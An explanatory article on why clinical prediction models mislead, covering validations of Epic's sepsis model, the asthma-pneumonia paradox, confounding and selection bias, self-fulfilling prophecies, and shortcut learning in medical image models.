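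Suppose a patient arrives at 8 a.m. with a fever. At 10 a.m. a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and at 1 p.m. a test shows that the kidneys are failing. One rule dates the onset of sepsis to treatment, at 10 a.m., and another to the time when the patient has met every criterion, at 1 p.m. An alert at 11 a.m. would be an hour late by the first rule and two hours early by the second, even though the doctor had already acted.

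These choices have large effects. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* compared three interpretations of Sepsis-3 onset in one intensive care database. Between 867 and 2,178 admissions counted as sepsis, depending on the interpretation. The interpretation changed the AUROC by up to 6%, while choosing the best type of model improved it by 1% to 5%. Doctors may also want to act well before any of these onsets. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition.

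### The first version in Michigan

Epic built the first version, a form of logistic regression, from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Singh told Malcom that Epic took the label from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. Its inputs also included antibiotics.

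*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's academic health system. It defined sepsis by combining government surveillance criteria with a rule that required both a diagnosis code and clinical signs. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

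With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709 (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients therefore had sepsis, and staff would have had to evaluate eight of them to find one case. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients without help from the model.

Epic disputed the conclusion. The company told TechTarget in a statement that the model was meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that the model would probably have identified those 183 in real use. It also objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital and had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net". In a statement quoted in the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic added that doctors and nurses should use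 a higher threshold.

The 183 patients would benefit if staff responded to the alerts, but the hospital would have had about 38 flagged hospitalisations for each of them. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more cases. It could not improve the AUROC, which does not depend on any one threshold, though tuning the model might have. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

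### Predictions before the first order

The 2021 comparison did not show how much of even the 0.63 came from clinicians' own actions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same institution, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's performance three times, with an earlier cut-off each time. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests a clinician was already considering sepsis.

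| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of planned treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital, so an alert carried almost no information. The middle row looks better partly because clinicians usually act before a patient meets the criteria, as they did in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. Between a clinician's order and the official onset, the model could give a high score because of the order, and that score would count as an early warning in the test.

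The results for separate orders fit this explanation. The AUROC was still 0.61 for predictions made before any order for fluids, but 0.53 for those made before an order for a blood culture, which doctors tend to request when they strongly suspect an infection. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

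The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may reflect missing data as well as the Epic model's reliance on clinicians, because an earlier cut-off leaves any model with less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 79 orders in their records when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. To estimate the effect of less data, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15 and the simple model's by 0.09, but the difference of 0.06 is only a rough estimate of reliance on clinicians, because missing data may not affect the two models equally.

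The length of each patient's record also matters, because the researchers represented each hospitalisation by its highest score before the cut-off. The model produced a new score every 20 minutes, so a patient who met the sepsis criteria after the median time of 5 hours had received about 15 scores by then. A patient without sepsis who stayed for the median of 86 hours could have received about 258, with many more chances of a high one. This may help to explain how the AUROC fell below 0.5. Yang and colleagues also call the first order a recognition proxy. It only approximates when clinicians recognised sepsis, so even the earliest predictions may reflect a clinician's suspicion.

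Epic responded that multiple organisations had studied the same model, according to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review. The article also noted that the Michigan researchers had tested the older version.

### Why results varied between hospitals

Sepsis may have been hard for the model to predict in Michigan. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest this may be because sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

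The fever model from the invented hospital shows how this could happen. Its AUROC is 0.80 when 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of the others have a fever. At a cancer centre where half of the patients without the disease have a fever for some other reason, its AUROC would be 0.65, even if the disease caused fever just as often as before.

However, the model could perform poorly in less specialised hospitals too. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the first version detected 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

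### The second version

Epic had revised the model by then. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that the company began to recommend training the model on each hospital's own data before use and adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. That definition was Sepsis-3, which did not exist when Epic developed the first version, according to a company statement in the AI Incident Database. The new model also combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weights.

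Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it to local data. They also repeated the analysis with an earlier cut-off, the first order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture. If a patient had no such order before meeting the Sepsis-3 criteria, the cut-off did not change. The last two columns of the table use the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of cases at each site.

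| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before first order | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

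The earlier cut-off lowered the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the first version in Kamran and colleagues' study. When the model correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the site. By this measure, Epic had greatly reduced the weakness that Kamran and colleagues found, even though the model still uses medications and procedures as inputs.

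Part of the improvement comes from testing on easier cases. When Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the first version on the same encounters, it scored 0.65 to 0.84, mostly better than in the earlier Michigan studies. Many of these encounters were short visits to the emergency department, where patients with sepsis are often easy to tell from those with minor complaints. The second version still outperformed the first at every site.

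The differences between sites resemble those in the nine-hospital study. The model did worst in Michigan and Oregon, where the data came from a single specialist centre that treats complex cases and where most sepsis began after the patient had left the emergency department. Thresholds also don't transfer well between sites. Catching 60% of cases in Michigan required an alert at a score of 14, so the threshold of 37 that worked at Emory would have missed many more there.

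The model also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour of care unless staff have already obtained a complete blood count. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour but had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan, so a reliable score for some of the earliest cases still depends on someone ordering the test.

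Staff could see the new model's alerts during the study, and an alert could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that the Sepsis-3 definition requires. A false alarm might then be recorded as sepsis and make the model look more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old one.

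### A silent test with three definitions

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by hiding the scores from staff. They ran a second version of the model, trained locally, on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States. The AUROC was 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with a definition based on the government's hospital quality measure, and 0.85 with the government's definition for public health surveillance. The share of encounters with sepsis also varied by definition, from 1.2% to 2.9%, although the patients and scores were the same.

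The overall AUROC was 0.89, which makes the task look easier than it is among sicker patients. About 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 using the Sepsis-3 definition.

Like Kamran and colleagues, these researchers tested predictions made before clinicians acted and concluded that performance did not fall significantly. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC stayed the same when they counted only predictions made before the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics. But they had set the onset of Sepsis-3 at the time of the culture or antibiotics, so excluding predictions made after those orders could hardly have changed the result.

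Lactate tests provide a better check because they are not part of the definition. Before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to rise when more of the patients have the disease, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The remaining patients were therefore probably sicker, and sepsis was probably more common among them and harder to pick out, so the lower AUROC need not mean that the model relied on the lactate order. Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the cut-off only for patients with an order and found a fall of at most 0.02 for lactate.

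### How many alerts are false?

In Dutta and colleagues' study, the second version of the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 21% of encounters at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. Staff would have had to evaluate about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In Michigan, the first version had flagged a similar share and required about eight evaluations per case, but it caught only 33% of cases. The comparison is rough because the patients and definitions differed, but it suggests that the second version misses far fewer cases and that most of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis.

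The burden looks heavier if every score counts separately, as it may for a nurse who gets repeated alerts about one patient. In Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for 8 hours reduced their number but did not make them more accurate.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the usual scoring method overstates how well these models perform. They ran the second version, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. For patients with sepsis they took the highest score in the 8 hours before onset, and for the others the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. But this method ignores false alarms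 that patients with sepsis set off more than 8 hours before onset. It also gives many patients without sepsis little time to set one off, since half of them left within about 5 hours.

The researchers then checked, at each hour of the stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next 8 hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they silenced each patient's alerts for 8 hours after the first alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later true ones. The locally trained models did better on individual predictions, with an AUROC of 0.84 over 8 hours in Dutta and colleagues' study. Local training may explain part of the gap, and so may Tuttle and colleagues' method of comparing patients at the same hour of their stay.

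Whether the alerts help patients has to be tested separately from the model's accuracy. In a randomised study in MetroHealth's emergency department, doctors and pharmacists saw the first version's alerts for only some patients. Those patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. An alert that only repeats one clinician's suspicion might still speed up treatment if it also reaches a pharmacist. Results elsewhere are mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics, while Dutta and colleagues describe one in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alerts. However, that hospital identified its sepsis patients from billing codes, and staff who had become more aware of sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients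 survived.

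## How can a dangerous condition look protective?

A dangerous condition can look protective when doctors treat patients who have it more intensively than other patients. If the treatment works well enough, those patients die less often, and a model trained on their records links the condition with a lower risk. In the best-known example, from the 1990s, a computer program learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. A condition can also look protective because of how patients entered the data.

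### The pneumonia study

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. Their 1997 paper, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults who had been in 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died there. Clinical experts chose 46 variables as inputs, including age, asthma, vital signs and laboratory results. The values were the most abnormal ones from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some were recorded after doctors had decided to admit the patient, which was the decision the models were supposed to help with.

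The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included logistic regression, a neural network, a naive Bayes model and a program that learns if-then rules. The main measure was how many patients died among those a model predicted would survive, since these were the candidates for treatment at home. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

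*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule-learning program in more detail. One of the program's rules predicted a high risk for anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group. One set of rules achieved this, classing 1,521 of the test patients as low risk, of whom 15 died.

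Neither of these papers mentions a rule about asthma. It comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original study. The paper reports that the program learned, from one of the project's data sets, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern in the data was real. The paper's explanation is that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that it more than made up for the asthma. The paper gives no figures to support this, and the 46 variables do not include intensive care, so the data could not confirm it.

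Every patient in the data had pneumonia, and the models predicted death, as *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) correctly states. Later writers sometimes describe the case as an error in diagnosis. Richens and colleagues, for example, mention a model trained "to diagnose pneumonia". Care after admission can change whether a patient survives, but not whether the patient arrived with pneumonia, so hidden treatment is mainly a problem for models that predict outcomes. It affects a diagnostic model when treatment starts before staff record the inputs, as with the drug that removed the fever in the invented hospital.

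### When good care hides a danger

Suppose a hospital treats 2,000 patients with pneumonia, half of whom have asthma. It sends 90% of the asthma patients to intensive care.

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Asthma, ordinary ward | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| All with asthma | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

A logistic regression with asthma as its only input would give it a weight of −0.55, because the odds of death are 0.57 times as high with asthma as without it. The model would predict a 6% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. Both figures are correct, and they should stay correct for next year's patients if doctors keep treating them the same way. van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this the risk "under current care".

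Now suppose the hospital frees up intensive care beds by moving everyone with a predicted risk below 8% to an ordinary ward. All 1,000 asthma patients go to the ward, and 150 of them die instead of 60. The model had correctly predicted deaths under the old policy, but the hospital needed a prediction for the new one.

Cooper and colleagues were aware of this problem. Their data covered only hospital patients, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues stated the same assumption. If the explanation involving intensive care is right, the assumption fails for asthma.

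### How a readable model exposed the problem

The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, according to Caruana and colleagues. On one data set, their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still judged them too risky to try on patients. Nobody could read what a network had learned, but the team assumed it had picked up the asthma pattern too.

The team could have corrected that pattern, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but it was more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, a neural network might have classed them as low risk and recommended sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression over the neural network. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its developers could see the weight and change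 it by hand.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data with a generalised additive model that was both accurate and easy to read. Like logistic regression, it adds up a separate score for each input, but the score can follow a curve instead of a straight line. Their version also adds scores for ten pairs of inputs. Each score depends on only one or two inputs, so a doctor can view the whole model as a series of graphs. Its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for logistic regression and 0.85 for two methods that are much harder to read.

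The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. Developers can remove such a score or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. The model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk, and these links had gone unnoticed in the original project. The researchers suspect that these patients also receive earlier or more intensive care. In the graph for age, the risk jumps slightly at 67, perhaps because people retire or change their health insurance around that age. It jumps again at 86, which could mean that doctors treat the oldest patients differently, or could be an artefact of the model.

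Correcting the asthma score by hand does not reveal the true risk, because the data contain no asthma patients whom doctors treated at home. Any new value, including zero, has to come from medical judgement. Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining the model might not help either, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs show correlations, and that some of the graphs would change if developers added or removed other inputs.

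Readers can also overlook a wrong score if it looks plausible. The asthma score stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous. If only 40% of the asthma patients in the example had gone to intensive care, 11% of all the asthma patients would have died. Asthma would then have looked slightly harmful, as doctors would expect, and probably nobody would have questioned the score. But the model would still have underestimated asthma patients' 15% risk of dying on an ordinary ward.

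### Predicting the risk under a particular treatment

A model that guides treatment should predict what would happen under each option. In the example, the hospital needed to know the risk of death if every asthma patient went to an ordinary ward. This risk, written P(death | asthma, do(ward)), is 15%. Van Geloven and colleagues call this a prediction under intervention. They want developers to state from the start which decision a model is meant to support.

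Adding the treatment to the inputs is not enough to prevent this error. The PREDICT model, which estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease, was built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand and includes blood pressure medication as an input. For one woman who smokes and takes the medication, it gives a five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes only the medication entry to "no", the estimate falls to 8%. People on the medication have often had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk and which the model does not include, so the lower estimate does not mean that she should stop taking it.

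Using only the records of treated patients has the same weakness. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 used data only from patients who received ECMO, but the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Developers can sometimes correct for the way doctors choose treatments. In the table above, the 100 asthma patients on the ward were typical of all the asthma patients. Suppose instead that doctors keep mostly mild cases on the ward. Half of all the asthma patients have mild pneumonia, with a 10% risk of death on a ward, and half have severe pneumonia, with a 20% risk. If 90 of the 100 patients on the ward are mild cases, 9 + 2 = 11 of them die, so the ward looks safer than it would be for everyone. The correction is to calculate the risk separately for mild and severe cases,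 then weight the results by how common each is among all the asthma patients:

P(death | asthma, do(ward)) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.15.

This correction works only under certain assumptions, which Doutreligne and colleagues set out for studies of treatment effects. As in their albumin study, the records must include every important confounder. If nobody had recorded how severe the pneumonia was, the developers could not have made the correction. The treatment must also be much the same for every patient who receives it, so "ordinary ward" should not cover very different kinds of care.

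Patients of every kind must also have some chance of receiving each treatment. Only ten severe cases stayed on the ward in the example, so the 20% figure depends on two deaths. Developers can check this assumption in the data, unlike the others. The Pittsburgh data did not meet it at all, because they included no patients treated at home.

A trial that assigns treatments at random avoids confounding, but trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Cooper and colleagues thought it would be unethical to choose at random who stayed at home, because some severely ill patients would have gone without hospital care. They planned instead to use records of patients treated in hospital and at home, and to make separate predictions for each setting.

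Long-term predictions are further complicated because patients may start a treatment after the prediction, which Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call treatment drop-in. For example, QRISK3 estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and British family doctors use it when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers did not account for people who started taking statins during those ten years. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a person may appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug. Sperrin and colleagues favour correcting for this with estimates of the drug's effect from clinical trials.

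### How patients get into the data

Hospital records can also mislead because they include only people who came to hospital. This selection can make two unrelated conditions appear associated, or reverse a real association. Statisticians call this Berkson's bias, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946.

Suppose 1,000 of a town's 10,000 people have diabetes, and diabetes raises the risk of a certain infection from 10% to 20%. Either condition can put someone in hospital.

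| | People in the town | Share who go to hospital | Patients in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes and infection | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Diabetes only | 800 | 20% | 160 |
| Infection only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 2% | 162 |

In the hospital, 120 of the 280 patients with diabetes have the infection (43%), compared with 450 of the 612 patients without diabetes (74%). Diabetes looks protective because patients without it are usually in hospital for the infection, much as people with a fever but no influenza are more likely to have a kidney infection. If diabetes had no effect on the infection, it would look even more protective, because the figures in the hospital would be 25% and 74%.

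This bias directly affects diagnosis, unlike hidden treatment after admission. A model trained at this hospital would treat diabetes as evidence against the infection, which would be right for the hospital's own patients but wrong for people who see a family doctor in the town. Butler and colleagues add that hospital patients are typically sicker than others and that a family doctor may already have referred them, so a model trained in a hospital may give the wrong probabilities in primary care.

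A similar bias could have contributed to the asthma pattern. If doctors sent people with asthma to hospital even for mild pneumonia, but sent others only when they were seriously ill, the asthma patients in hospital would die less often even without better care. Caruana and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and data on hospital patients alone cannot rule it out.

Developers can create the same kind of distortion through their choice of inputs. In an analysis of more than 17 million British adults, current smokers appeared less likely to die of covid-19 than non-smokers. van Geloven and colleagues think this is probably because the model also included respiratory disease. Smoking does part of its harm by causing lung disease, so comparing people with the same lung health hides that part. Also, non-smokers with lung disease must have it for another reason, perhaps a genetic weakness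 that also makes covid-19 more dangerous. The analysts had warned against interpreting the result causally, but France almost excluded smokers from its measures to protect vulnerable people.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, the model affects who gets treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still appear accurate.

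In one example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

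With invented numbers, the effect on the AUROC looks like this:

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUROC rises because the difference between the two groups has grown. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUROC cannot fall in simple settings like this one, where everyone used to receive a treatment that harms neither group and the hospital then withholds it from the group with the worse prognosis. Their proof covers only models with a single yes-or-no input and assumes that doctors always follow the model. The evidence beyond the proof comes from simulations, not real hospitals.

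Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. The researchers also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not improved their treatment decisions. Either the doctors treated patients as before, or their changes did not affect the outcome.

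Retraining can hide the harm again, because a model fitted to the new records would predict 20% and appear well calibrated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted chance of 9%, does not receive ECMO, and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival, even if ECMO has improved. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced.

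Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, points out that a prediction can also fulfil itself without changing the outcome. A patient who would have died anyway might die in a different way because the prediction led doctors to withdraw treatment. That patient's record may look the same as the record of someone the treatment would have saved.

Conversely, a useful model can appear to get worse. Suppose a model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure stays up, and the warning counts as a false alarm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain poor results such as those of the Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan, but they offer no evidence that it does.

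They recommend testing a model by giving it to randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials, but warn that they are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues suggested such a trial for their pneumonia models. The models would be worth using if doctors with access to them treated more patients at home, without more deaths or serious complications.

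## What do image-reading models mistake for signs of disease?

A model that reads medical images can rely on almost anything that regularly accompanies a disease in its training images, such as a chest drain, a hospital's marker on the film or a surgeon's pen mark. An X-ray shows the body, but like a list of test orders, it also reflects what staff did, including which machine they used, how they positioned the patient and sometimes what treatment the patient had already received. The training label usually gives the diagnosis without marking where it appears in the image, so a neural network can learn any feature that helps predict the label.

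### Where the shortcuts come from

*RoentMod*, which presents a program for editing chest X-rays, lists three well-established sources of shortcuts: medical devices, the care setting and patients' demographic characteristics.

| Source | Example | Why it predicts the disease | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, or preparation for it | A chest drain, or a pen mark beside a mole | Doctors already knew of the disease or suspected it | Before anyone suspects the disease |
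| Place of care | A portable scanner, or a marker on the film | Sicker patients go there | Where the equipment or the mix of patients differs |
| Demographic difference | Signs of age or sex | The disease is more common in some groups | Where the groups differ less, or in another way |

Each row has a different causal structure. A collapsed lung leads doctors to insert a drain, so the drain is a care-process signal, like a test order. How ill patients are affects both which scanner staff use and how likely pneumonia is, so severity confounds the link between scanner and pneumonia, neither of which causes the other. Age can be a real cause of disease, so a model that uses it is not always making a mistake.

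### Drains and pen marks

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it with a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain.

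The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test images. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure of 0.87 hid this difference, because 80% of the cases had a drain. The network did worse on the patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

Newer models may still rely on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. This gap is much smaller than the earlier one, but it may understate the problem, because drains cannot help the model tell who has a pneumothorax within a group where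 everyone has a drain. The drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax were also unreliable. A program had supplied them, and when the researchers looked at five of those images, three labelled "no drain" did contain one.

Developers of correction methods still use the chest drain as a test case. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), for example, builds training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain.

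Pen marks can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Doctors may mark a suspicious mole with purple ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma-detecting network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, according to M3 India's summary (2019), and linked the ink to a higher rate of false alarms.

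The group later tested how the scale bars that some cameras add to skin images affect the network. Physician's Weekly reports that the network still detected 87% to 96% of melanomas. But with four of the scale bars, the share of benign moles it correctly cleared (its specificity) fell to between 0% and 43.9%. Perhaps scale bars were more common in the training images of melanomas, but the summary does not give a cause.

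### Recognising the hospital

A network can also predict disease by recognising where the image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, for testing.

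A network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The pooled figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. In most pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the first therefore came from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so the network could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that rated every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using the X-ray, scored 0.861.

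A separate network, used to recognise the hospital, correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. Another network identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). A model built for a single hospital can therefore also predict pneumonia from where an X-ray was taken instead of from signs of disease.

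To test whether networks use such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
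| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospitals differed more, the network did better on their own patients and worse on those in Indiana. In the first row, 99% of the patients with pneumonia but 47% of the others came from Mount Sinai, so recognising the hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.76. In Indiana, where all the patients came from one hospital system, the same method would give 0.5.

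The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there had a pneumonia label. Networks trained at just one hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at home. Pooling the original data did not clearly do harm either, since the network trained on the pooled data scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the single-hospital networks. The danger was that a buyer would see its score of 0.931 on X-rays from the original hospitals and expect too much of it elsewhere. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates also came from labelling, because Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

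Developers can try to remove a known shortcut during training. One such shortcut is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the patient, because staff often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a network whose predictions did not depend on this direction, which improved results at an outside hospital.

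### Covid-19 and beer

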